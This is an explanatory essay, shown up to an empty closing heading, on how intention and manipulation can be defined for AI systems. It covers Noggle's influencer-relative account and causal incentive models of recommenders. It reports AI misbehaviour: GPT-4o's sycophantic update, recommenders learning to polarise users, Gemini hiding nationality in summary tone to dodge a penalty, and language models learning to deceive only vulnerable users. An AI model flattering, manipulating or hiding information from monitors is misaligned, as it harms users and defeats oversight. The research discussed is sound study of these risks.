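# Functional and behavioral definitions of intention for AI agents, applied to manipulation

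## Why manipulation by machines raises the question of intention

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or do that most of us find suspect even when it involves no lies or threats. Philosophers have tried to define it since the late 1970s, and many of their definitions refer to the manipulator's intentions. Much of the influence on people now comes from software, and it is unclear whether software has intentions. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have therefore proposed definitions of intention that an engineer could apply to a program without first settling whether it has a mind.

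An algorithm can test many versions of a digital platform's interface, with different content, notifications and wording, and keep those that raise engagement (how long and how often people use the platform). After enough rounds, the remaining versions may flatter or alarm users, because flattered and alarmed people come back, even though nobody programmed the algorithm to flatter anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) uses a case of this kind to raise the question of whether an algorithm can manipulate people when it lacks the intent that a human making the same choices would have had.

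Something close to this happened in April 2025 at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company chose a handful of updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, from many candidates based on their scores for intelligence and safety, then tested them on some users. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought this version felt off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery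 in check. The model had ended up validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and OpenAI wrote that it had intended none of this.

The real case is messier than the textbook one, since people made the final decision knowing their colleagues had misgivings. That can fairly be called careless, but carelessness is different from aiming to flatter, and the engineers say they were trying to build a better assistant. The model itself may have aimed to make users think well of themselves, because its training had rewarded whatever earned a thumbs-up. Or perhaps nothing aimed at this, and the flattery survived training as a useful mutation survives natural selection. Which of these is right seems to affect whether anyone manipulated the users.

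### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a platform has to show something at the top of the screen. Some defenders of "nudges" (small design choices meant to steer people towards better decisions) conclude that choosing the arrangement on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but Jones takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump, which differs from the others because of Jones's aim.

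Definitions that AI developers use have the same element. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence in which the influencer (the person or system exerting the influence) is open about its goals and uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the scrutiny of the target (the person being influenced). Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Coercion forcibly narrows the target's options. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact and even relies on it, as when a mugger counts on the victim to respond sensibly to a threat.

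Carroll and colleagues also offer a quick way to sort cases. People who know that someone is influencing them are being persuaded if they assent and coerced if they do not, so manipulation must be covert. This is probably too simple, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and many would call the nagging manipulative. Not everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, either. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, and dressing up for an interview gives the employer little evidence about how the applicant usually looks, yet neither is an obvious case of manipulation.

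Philosophers' accounts of what makes influence manipulative fall into three rough groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason or impairs it. The second treats manipulation as trickery, in which the influencer induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or passes off a bad reason as a good one. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail.

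The flattering chatbot fits the trickery family best. When a user mockingly asked it whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, and a less sceptical user might have believed it. If users do not notice that flattery keeps them talking, the chatbot arguably fits the bypassing family too. It fits the pressure family poorly, although an interface that sends increasingly urgent notifications would fit better.

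Definitions in all three families contain words for purpose. Among those that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, Jason Hanna refers to the "intentional use" of nonrational means, Robert Noggle to an "attempt" to make someone's attitudes fall short of an ideal, and Michael Kligman and Charles Culver to pressure applied in "a deliberate and calculated way". Applying any of these definitions to the interface algorithm requires asking whether it attempts, intends or calculates anything.

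Current work on AI has not settled this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which more than 100 experts advised, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledges that researchers dispute where the line falls. The report also warns that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects, and gives the example of products that developers have optimised for engagement, including some AI companions. Studies have found that these products can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. This warning is hard to reconcile with the definition. If manipulation is influence to achieve a goal,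 an unintended manipulative effect must still serve some goal, and it is unclear whether that goal belongs to the developer, who wanted engagement and not dependence, or to the product.

Work at Google DeepMind has a similar gap between definition and measurement. Akbulut and colleagues included "deliberately" in their definition. Then, in studies with 10,101 participants, they measured how often Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues, both when they instructed it to use such cues and when they gave it only a covert goal. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the cues for their effect on the listener.

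Some philosophers hold that manipulation does not require intention. Carroll and colleagues point out that a definition based only on covertness, harm and incentives would count some accidents as manipulation. Many learning systems sometimes act at random in order to explore, and a single random action could influence a user covertly and harmfully and happen to be of a kind that the system's training rewards. Including intention in the definition raises a different problem, because researchers do not agree on how to measure it.

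### What "intention" means here

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intention" itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) begins with the different forms intention takes. One is intention for the future, as when someone intends to write a book review before opening the book. The philosopher Michael Bratman stresses that such intentions involve commitment, which makes them more than strong desires. Another is the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a person types with the intention of writing an opening sentence. This purpose explains what the person is doing now.

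Acting with a purpose is narrower than acting intentionally. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. Many would say that he poisons the household intentionally, but their deaths are not his purpose. The AI literature would call the poisoning a side effect, meaning an outcome that an agent causes, perhaps knowingly, but that is not part of its reason for acting.

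Philosophers use "intentionality" for the power of minds and mental states to be *about* things. A belief about dinosaurs has it, and so do memories, fears and hopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the everyday sense. A recommender system might contain a record about a user's taste for comedies, but that alone would not give the system the aim of changing that taste.

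Writers on AI do not always distinguish a system's general capacity for intention from its intention in a particular act. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes a "Functional Intentionality Test" that scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and combines the scores into an index. The index may help a regulator decide how closely to watch a system, but it would not show which outcome the system was aiming for when it told a user that an idea was brilliant.

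The sense of intention that matters for manipulation is purpose, the intention with which an agent acts. A flattering remark can be manipulative even if the speaker has no plan for later action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises this sense and distinguishes it from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states. The intention it defines can be called functional, because it is ascribed based on the part that an outcome plays in explaining the agent's choice, with no claim about consciousness.

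### A small causal model

The formal definitions all use the same few tools, which one example can introduce. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that shows a user either a political or an apolitical post. The post affects the user's opinion, and both affect how often the user clicks. A causal graph of this example has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects: post → opinion, post → clicks, opinion → clicks. The post is the *decision*, the opinion is a *chance variable*, and the clicks are the *utility*, the quantity the system is trained to maximise.

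In an example with invented numbers, half of all users are irritable on a given day and half are calm. An irritable user who sees a political post becomes polarised, and everyone else stays moderate. Clicks depend on the post and the user's opinion as follows.

| | Moderate opinion | Polarised opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 1 click | 4 clicks |
| Apolitical post | 2 clicks | 0 clicks |

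The table is the *utility function*, which gives a number for each way things can turn out. The user's mood is a background variable, which has a probability in the model but no cause. A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable, and here the two settings are irritable and calm. The graph, the functions and the probabilities together make up a *structural causal influence model*.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's decision for everything it might observe. If the system observes nothing about the user and does not randomise, it has two policies. Always showing political posts earns 4 clicks from the irritable half and 1 from the calm half, or 2.5 on average. Always showing apolitical posts earns 2. If the system could read the user's mood, it could also show political posts to irritable users and apolitical posts to calm ones, which would earn an average of 3. The best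 policy is the one with the highest expected utility, so a system that could read moods would show political posts to irritable users, who are the ones those posts polarise.

An *intervention* is a change that someone imposes on a variable from outside, replacing its usual causes. For example, an intervention could hold every user's opinion at "moderate", whatever the system shows. Researchers write this as do(opinion = moderate), and it removes the arrow from post to opinion in the graph. Always showing political posts now earns 1 click and always showing apolitical posts still earns 2, so the ranking of the two policies reverses.

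A *counterfactual* describes how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Suppose an irritable user saw a political post, became polarised and clicked four times. To work out what she would have done if the system had shown her an apolitical post, we keep her setting fixed (she is still irritable), change the post and recompute her response. She stays moderate and clicks twice.

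Everitt and colleagues also need a nested counterfactual, the number of times she would have clicked on the *political* post if she had held the opinion that the *apolitical* post would have left her with. She would have been moderate and clicked once, so three of her four clicks came through the political post's effect on her opinion.

### What the model leaves out

These tools let researchers ask which outcomes a system acts to bring about. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the test of Ward and colleagues: an agent caused an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain to occur regardless. The paper calls this definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic", which appeals to engineers because they can change an outcome in a model or a simulation and see what the system does.

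But nothing in the table of clicks marks "polarised" as bad. The arithmetic would be the same if the word were "well-informed". This is a serious omission for some accounts of manipulation, which require the influencer to aim at a state of mind that is faulty by the influencer's own ideals. Suppose a campaigner stirs up anger that she shares and believes the facts warrant, and a consultant stirs up the same anger while thinking it groundless. They might pick the same posts, for the same purpose, and benefit equally. On these accounts, only the consultant manipulates. The formal definitions specify what an agent acts for. Does an AI system have anything equivalent to the consultant's low opinion of the anger, and could a definition based only on choices, causes and rewards identify it?

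## Manipulation as a departure from the influencer's own ideals

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed the view on which the consultant manipulates and the campaigner does not. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts with eight cases that he expects most people to call manipulation. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer and persuades a woman to withdraw her life savings. In another, from Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. In a third, an adult sulks until his friend gives in. In a fourth, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Several of the cases involve no lie, so Noggle needed something other than deception to explain what they have in common.

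His answer is that each influencer tries to lead someone astray. There are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Hardly anyone's mental states meet these ideals, and people act manipulatively when they try to make someone else's fall further short.

### Ideals for belief, attention, desire and emotion

A belief should be true, and lying is an attempt to give someone a false one. But Iago manipulates Othello in many ways without lying outright. Noggle therefore adds the ideal that people who are thinking something over should attend to all and only the true beliefs that bear on it. An influencer can lead someone away from this ideal with red herrings or by omitting relevant facts, as a charity does when it fails to mention that a very large share of donations goes to overheads.

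A person's desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Temptation works against this ideal, because a tempted person knows what would be best but wants something else more. The conditioning that Skinner's students used on him also works against it, if it made him want to be near the door without giving him any reason to think he should be there.

Emotions should fit the situation. Noggle imagines that Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. Emotions should also direct attention to what matters for the decision at hand. In another example, Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings them up while the couple are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. If he does this hoping that an anxious Jill will be easier to bully, he acts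 manipulatively, even though her worry may be reasonable.

Whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the target, so these ideals don't rule out any particular technique. Vivid descriptions of starving children may get someone to give a famine the weight it deserves, and a therapist may use conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

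### Why the influencer's ideals count

People disagree about how angry someone should be or which facts are relevant, and no procedure settles such disagreements. The ideals in the definition could be the objectively correct ones (if there are any), the target's or the influencer's. Noggle chooses the influencer's, specifically what the influencer considers ideal *for the target*, so his account is influencer-relative.

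He argues for this partly by comparing manipulation to lying. Someone who says something he believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Whether a person lies therefore depends on that person's own beliefs. If lying is one kind of manipulative action, it would be odd for the other kinds to depend on someone else's beliefs.

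Noggle also has a practical reason. An influencer may not know what the target considers ideal, or what is in fact ideal, but he can know what he himself thinks. Noggle wants a rule against manipulation that people can apply to their own conduct, since it makes little sense to forbid something people can't tell they are doing. The drawback is that other people often can't tell when someone is breaking the rule. Noggle accepts this and concludes that we should teach people to feel guilty about manipulating rather than try to set up a system of punishment for it.

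The philosopher Claudia Mills had proposed a similar definition in 1995. She describes a manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" while knowing they are bad, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Noggle acknowledges a debt to Mills but thinks her definition misses cases in which nobody offers a reason, such as temptation. It also seems to miss some cases that do involve reasons. Dunstan's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Manipulation and Influence*, describes two colleagues, Bill and Ben, who are both candidates for promotion. Bill knows this and urges Ben to quit. He gives only good reasons, which are Ben's long commute and the poor managers, but never mentions the promotion. Noggle's ideal for attention covers this case because Bill is trying to keep Ben from considering something that Bill knows is relevant.

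The political theorist Keith Dowding sets out conditions for persuasion in a democracy instead of defining manipulation. By the encyclopedia's account, he forbids persuaders to appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. This is stricter than Mills's definition. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, which she does not care about. Her reasons aren't bad, so she doesn't manipulate on Mills's definition, but they don't move her, so she appears to break Dowding's rule. Klenk thinks that she does manipulate and that Noggle's account can't explain why, since voters are right to accept good arguments. But Noggle's account may be able to explain it if she also wants voters to believe that she cares, because she is then trying to give them a belief she knows to be false.

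### Aim, standard and mismatch

Noggle calls manipulation an "intentionally characterized action", meaning that an act is manipulative only if the influencer has the relevant intention. That intention has three parts, which together make up the departure condition. The influencer *aims* at some state of the target's mind, he holds a *standard* for states of that kind, and there is a *mismatch* because the state he aims at is faulty by his own standard. A person can hold a standard without being able to put it into words, but whether a machine can is a harder question. The campaigner and the consultant have the same aim and may even share a standard, such as that anger should be in proportion to the offence, but only the consultant thinks that this anger would be out of proportion.

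Noggle's example of Smith, who makes Jones angry, shows how much an observer would have to find out: how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his own behaviour to change that. To use invented numbers, suppose Smith thinks Jones's anger should be at 3 on a ten-point scale, believes it is at 2, and means to push it to 7. Smith is trying to move Jones from 1 point away from the ideal to 4 points away, so he acts manipulatively. Now suppose Smith believes Jones is at 10 and means to calm him down to 7. Jones would still end up angrier than Smith thinks he should be, but Smith is trying to move him closer to the ideal.

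Suppose *w* is the level of anger Smith thinks is warranted, *b* is how angry Smith thinks Jones is beforehand, and *a* is the level Smith is aiming for. Smith meets the departure condition only if |*a* − *w*| > |*b* − *w*|. Jones's actual anger and the level that is actually warranted do not affect whether Smith meets it.

### Aiming at a faulty state and aiming at the fault

"Trying to lead someone astray" is ambiguous. Klenk asks whether the manipulator has to aim at a *faulty* mental state or only at a *particular* one. The swindler wants his victim to believe that he is a police officer because the belief will get him the money. He knows the belief is false, but he doesn't want it to be, since it would work just as well if it were true and its being false could get him caught. Iago would also have lost nothing if Desdemona had really been unfaithful, and his task would have been easier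 because he could have shown Othello the evidence.

So a definition that required the influencer to want the fault as such would exclude nearly all manipulators. Dunstan imagines an exception, a prisoner who lies to his jailers only because he enjoys manipulating people who have power over him. He does aim at falsehood, since it would presumably spoil his fun if one of his stories turned out to be true. But a definition that covers this prisoner and leaves out Iago can't be right.

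Noggle's wording sometimes suggests the more demanding reading, as when he refers to an "insincere, conniving intention", but his account of lying does not. The liar intends the listener to believe a proposition, and the liar's own disbelief is separate from that intention. If the rest of the account works the same way, the influencer only has to aim at a state he regards as faulty, whether or not the fault is useful to him.

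This reading also answers one of Klenk's objections. Klenk argues that manipulators care about what people do, so violating an ideal is a side effect of manipulation and not its aim. His example is a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose healthier dishes. The manager wants them to eat salad and has no wish for them to choose it on poor grounds. But suppose he is counting on the salad's position to attract more attention than he thinks it deserves. That attention is then his means, and people aim at their means as well as their ends. Only the fact that it is excessive is a side effect. If he thinks the salad deserves the extra attention, his influence doesn't depart from his ideals, and Noggle would have to call the arrangement counselling. Klenk thinks the manager is manipulating the pupils, but someone who disagrees can still accept everything Klenk says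 about what the manager wants.

### The sincere zealot and the lucky liar

A zealot who spreads a falsehood that he believes has an aim and a standard but no mismatch between them. Noggle therefore accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears because he thinks them justified is not acting manipulatively. The racist may well be acting worse than someone who only pretends to be a racist, because he holds those pernicious beliefs, but racism and manipulation are different vices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly writes in *Manipulation* (2025) that someone who sincerely denies climate change may be reckless or negligent but is not a liar.

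Even a sincere zealot can depart from his own ideals, because he may believe his conclusion but argue for it in ways that he thinks are worthless. Klenk imagines that Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden and thinks there is ample evidence in favour of doing so, but Bart distrusts every source that could supply it. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the emblem of Biden's party. Bart ends up with a belief that is badly grounded by Kelly's own standard, so Kelly meets the departure condition, though Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation. Noggle says that leading someone into a bad state of mind is manipulation even when it is a step towards a good one, although it may sometimes be permissible.

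Sincerity is even less of an excuse when the influencer tries to change someone's desires, because the ideal for desires is that they follow that person's own judgement. A host may sincerely think that giving up alcohol is silly, but if he puts a drink in front of a friend who has decided to abstain, he is still trying to make her want something she thinks she shouldn't have. To count as not manipulating her, he would have to reject that ideal.

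A more troubling problem is that a self-serving belief can excuse an influencer if it is sincere. On Noggle's view, a child who sulks because he really believes his wishes matter more than other people's does not act manipulatively. The same reasoning would excuse a salesman who has talked himself into believing in a useless product. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that the validity of the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state has to matter in an account like Noggle's. He proposes requiring the influencer to identify with the target. This would probably make the child and the salesman count as manipulative, but it would weaken Noggle's practical argument, since people are poor judges of whether they have tried hard enough to see things from someone else's side.

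A liar whose lie happens to be true is the opposite of the zealot. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that the roof is sound while believing that it leaks. Unknown to him, a neighbour fixed it last week, so the buyer ends up with a true belief. On Noggle's account, the seller has lied and acted manipulatively. The account doesn't settle whether he succeeded in manipulating the buyer, because it defines the attempt. A researcher who checked only whether the buyer's beliefs were true would find no sign of manipulation.

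### Joan's presents and the reckless influencer

An example from the philosopher Kate Manne, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a problem for defining manipulation by the influencer's aim. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who give her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. One response is to deny that she manipulates anyone. Another is to say that aims can be unconscious, and that Joan spends so much in order to make her relatives feel guilty, even though she would sincerely deny it. But if Joan can manipulate without being in a position to know it, this undermines one of Noggle's reasons for choosing the influencer's ideals, which was that influencers are always in a position to know whether they are manipulating.

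Even an unconscious aim may not make Joan a manipulator on Noggle's account. She thinks that her relatives neglect her, so she may also think that they ought to feel guilty. The guilt she aims to cause would then match what she thinks they should feel, as with the sulking child. To count her as a manipulator, Noggle would have to suppose that on some level she thinks the guilt is excessive or about the wrong thing (an unreturned present instead of months of neglect). But the presents seem manipulative even without that assumption.

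The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation doesn't require an intention to lead someone astray. In the passage the encyclopedia quotes, she says it is enough to aim at getting people to do what one wants, "together with recklessness" in how one goes about it. She adds that manipulators need not be aware of having this aim. For example, a fundraiser might try out sad stories on donors and keep whichever brings in the most money, without ever asking himself whether the stories are typical or how much pity they merit. He may have a standard for when pity is warranted, but he has never compared it with the pity he aims to evoke.

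Whether the fundraiser meets the departure condition depends on how strong the mismatch has to be. Perhaps he has to think the pity is excessive, or perhaps it is enough that he doesn't think it appropriate. Noggle's paper contains both versions. Early on, he defines direct deception as asserting something that the speaker "does not believe", which would include speakers with no opinion either way. When he later explains the parallel with lying, he describes the liar as thinking the proposition is false. The weaker version would cover the fundraiser, but also a lot of ordinary persuasion, because people constantly appeal to feelings they have never assessed. Klenk goes further and makes a lack of concern for the target's reasons the defining feature of manipulation.

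### Objective ideals and the target's ideals

Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not refer to trying. She defines manipulating someone as directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she "falls short of ideals" for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. The self-interest condition excludes much of the well-meant manipulation that Noggle includes. Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently with regard to whose ideals count. Jason Hanna argues that the standard is objective, and the encyclopedia cites Sunstein's earlier work for the same view.

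The best argument for an objective standard is based on what happens to the target. People frightened by a sincere racist are just as mistaken as people frightened by a cynical one, and may be just as badly off. If manipulation matters because of what it does to people, whether the influencer thinks the fear is justified seems irrelevant. Noggle's own explanation of why manipulation is wrong somewhat supports this argument. He writes that it is wrong because the ideals really are ideal, so leading people away from them thwarts their goals as rational and moral agents. But influencers can have bad ideals. A racist might try to make a rival less prejudiced because he thinks tolerance will weaken the rival. By Noggle's definition he acts manipulatively, yet if he succeeds, the rival ends up closer to the truth. Noggle can say at most that the racist tried to do a wrong and failed.

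Dunstan argues against the objective standard using the example of scholars who taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four humours. The scholars were wrong, but they were honest and presumably had good reasons for what they taught. If the facts set the standard, they were manipulating their apprentices, and since religions contradict one another, at least some sincere preachers must be manipulators too. Dunstan finds it close to absurd to describe these people in the same terms as an abusive husband. A defender of objective ideals could reply that the ideal for belief should be good use of the evidence rather than truth. Under that ideal, the scholars would not count as manipulators, though many zealots still would.

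Judging manipulation by the target's own ideals seems to misclassify some cases, even though people often know best what fits their values. As Dunstan notes, this standard counts it as manipulative to honestly try to convince people of something they consider false, but not to lie to someone who already believes the falsehood. A case from Noggle raises the same problem. Two rivals are having dinner with the person they both admire. One mentions a new finding in chemistry, the other's field, knowing that this will set him off on a long and tedious rumination. The chemist may be grateful for what he takes to be relevant news. But his rival thinks it a distraction from what matters to him that evening, and it seems clear that she is manipulating him.

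The influencer's standard therefore seems the best guide to what the influencer was doing, which we need to know to decide whom to trust or blame, but it is much less useful for understanding what happened to the target.

### The Mistake Account

Noggle's 1996 definition has trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark is a horrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. It is hard to say which of Carola's mental states is supposed to be faulty. She knows the food is bad, and if she is afraid, her fear may be appropriate.

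In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tried to fix this by arguing that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging while knowing that she shouldn't. Acting akratically is a mistake, and so is having a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, so he redefined manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. His book *Manipulation* (2025) expands this into what he calls the Mistake Account and argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes.

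Noggle summarises the new account in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, where he acknowledges that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. Carola's case is one reason for doubt, because if she believes Mark's threat, eating the dinner could be what she thinks she has most reason to do.

The new account is fairly clear about whose standard counts in cases of pressure, because an akratic choice is a mistake by the *target's* judgement, whatever the influencer thinks of it. In cases of trickery, the mistake is adopting a faulty mental state, but the summary leaves open whose standard determines what is faulty. Noggle suggests that the account could also be put in terms of tracking reasons, but this raises the same difficulty, since a person's objective reasons can differ from the reasons she thinks she has.

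His position on intention has shifted more visibly. The 2020 definition still contains the word "attempt". In the summary of the 2025 account, manipulation is influence that "operates by inducing a mistake", which describes how the influence works but not what the influencer was trying to do. Taken literally, this would reverse some of the earlier verdicts. The lucky liar would no longer manipulate the buyer, unless trusting a liar is itself a mistake, and the sincere zealot would manipulate his listeners if the facts decide what counts as a mistake. Noggle draws neither conclusion in the entry, and he could easily add an intention requirement. But in the March 2026 revision, he writes that Baron and Manne offer "compelling reasons" to think it too strong to require an intention to lead the target astray, which is the intention that made an action manipulative in his 1996 account.

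## Incentives to influence people

If requiring an intention to lead people astray is too demanding, it might be enough to require that the influencer stands to gain from changing the target's mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that some definitions of manipulation between humans already mention a benefit to the manipulator. An engineer can check for such a benefit before building a system by diagramming what the system can affect and what it earns reward for.

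### Control incentives and the path test

Everitt and colleagues call the relevant kind of benefit an *instrumental control incentive*. They start from a *causal influence diagram*, which is the graph of a structural causal influence model without the functions and probabilities. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent's utility would change when its decision influenced that variable separately from everything else the decision affects.

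More exactly, let *X′* be the value that a variable *X* would have had if the agent had made some other decision. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, E[*U* | do(*X* = *X′*)] ≠ E[*U*], where *U* is utility and both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes.

In the recommender example, which uses invented click numbers, always showing political posts earns an average of 2.5 clicks. The same posts would earn an average of only 1 click if users' opinions were what apolitical posts would have produced. Because these averages differ, the system has a control incentive on opinion.

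The inequality doesn't show whether the system gains by changing opinions or by leaving them alone. Suppose polarised users clicked on political posts once instead of four times. The best policy would then be to show apolitical posts, which get an average of 2 clicks and polarise nobody. If the system showed those same posts but users had the opinions that political posts would have given them, half would be polarised and ignore the posts, so the average would fall to 1. The system would therefore still have a control incentive on opinion, even though it gets the most clicks by leaving opinions alone.

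Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to utility. An incentive is impossible without such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because that also depends on the actual probabilities and utilities.

The test excludes side effects. A political post may change how a user votes, but if votes don't affect clicks, the recommender has no incentive to control votes, even if every optimal policy happens to change them. The test also excludes things the recommender can't influence. It would get more clicks if everyone were irritable, but in the model its posts don't affect mood.

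### A recommender that earns reward over time

A platform makes many recommendations to the same person. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) models a system that repeatedly recommends an item and records the user's response. In the model, the system learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at maximising a numerical reward. Each recommendation can change the user's interests, which affect how she responds to later ones.

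If the system maximises the sum of its rewards, it has an incentive to change the user's interests, because today's recommendation affects tomorrow's interests and therefore later clicks. That incentive disappears if the system maximises only the reward for the current item, since later clicks are not part of its utility. But even this one-step system has an incentive to influence the user if the influence takes effect before the click, as in the example from Everitt and colleagues, where the post changes the user's opinion before she clicks. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that one-step incentives partly explain the spread of angry posts and clickbait.

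Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes people's opinions or interests as part of a policy for maximising engagement. To test whether a system would learn this, they simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that chose 30 times between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

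The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It first tested articles to identify which side a user was on, then mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half of the session, it collected clicks from the user, who was now more polarised. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, whom such articles did not polarise. A simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, performed about as well. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the system kept learning the polarising strategy.

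The simulation has a built-in polarisation effect, loosely based on studies of social media users. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learning system can find and use such an effect, but weak evidence about how much a recommender could polarise real people.

### Incentives that systems do not act on

The definition of a control incentive refers only to optimal policies, and training may not produce one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. For example, a recommender might perform better if unpredictable users left the platform, but it might never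 learn to drive them away if its training ignores which users return.

Small changes in training can reveal an incentive. In one test, a program has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable later, which reduces future errors. Ordinary training did not produce this behaviour. Training many copies side by side and periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth often did, even though the measure of performance had not changed. An algorithm that keeps whichever version of an interface raises engagement selects in the same way, so it could favour versions that change users even if none was designed to.

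Language models can also fail to follow an incentive. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, and then to accept or reject applicants using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept encoding it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality, and therefore rarely tried the behaviour that would have been rewarded.

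*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in the base version of Qwen2.5. The model's internal activations strongly reflected which of two actions in a game had the better payoff, but its choices reflected this only weakly. The result suggests that a model can represent an advantage that has little effect on its choices, although the incentive here was a payoff in a game rather than a reward in training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes incentive analysis as descriptive and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

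Still, training on users' approval can produce the behaviour that an incentive analysis would predict. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

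Finding an incentive is a reason to look for manipulation, but it does not establish an intention. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires the same kind of path through the graph as a control incentive. However, they explain that intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

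### Manipulative output without an incentive

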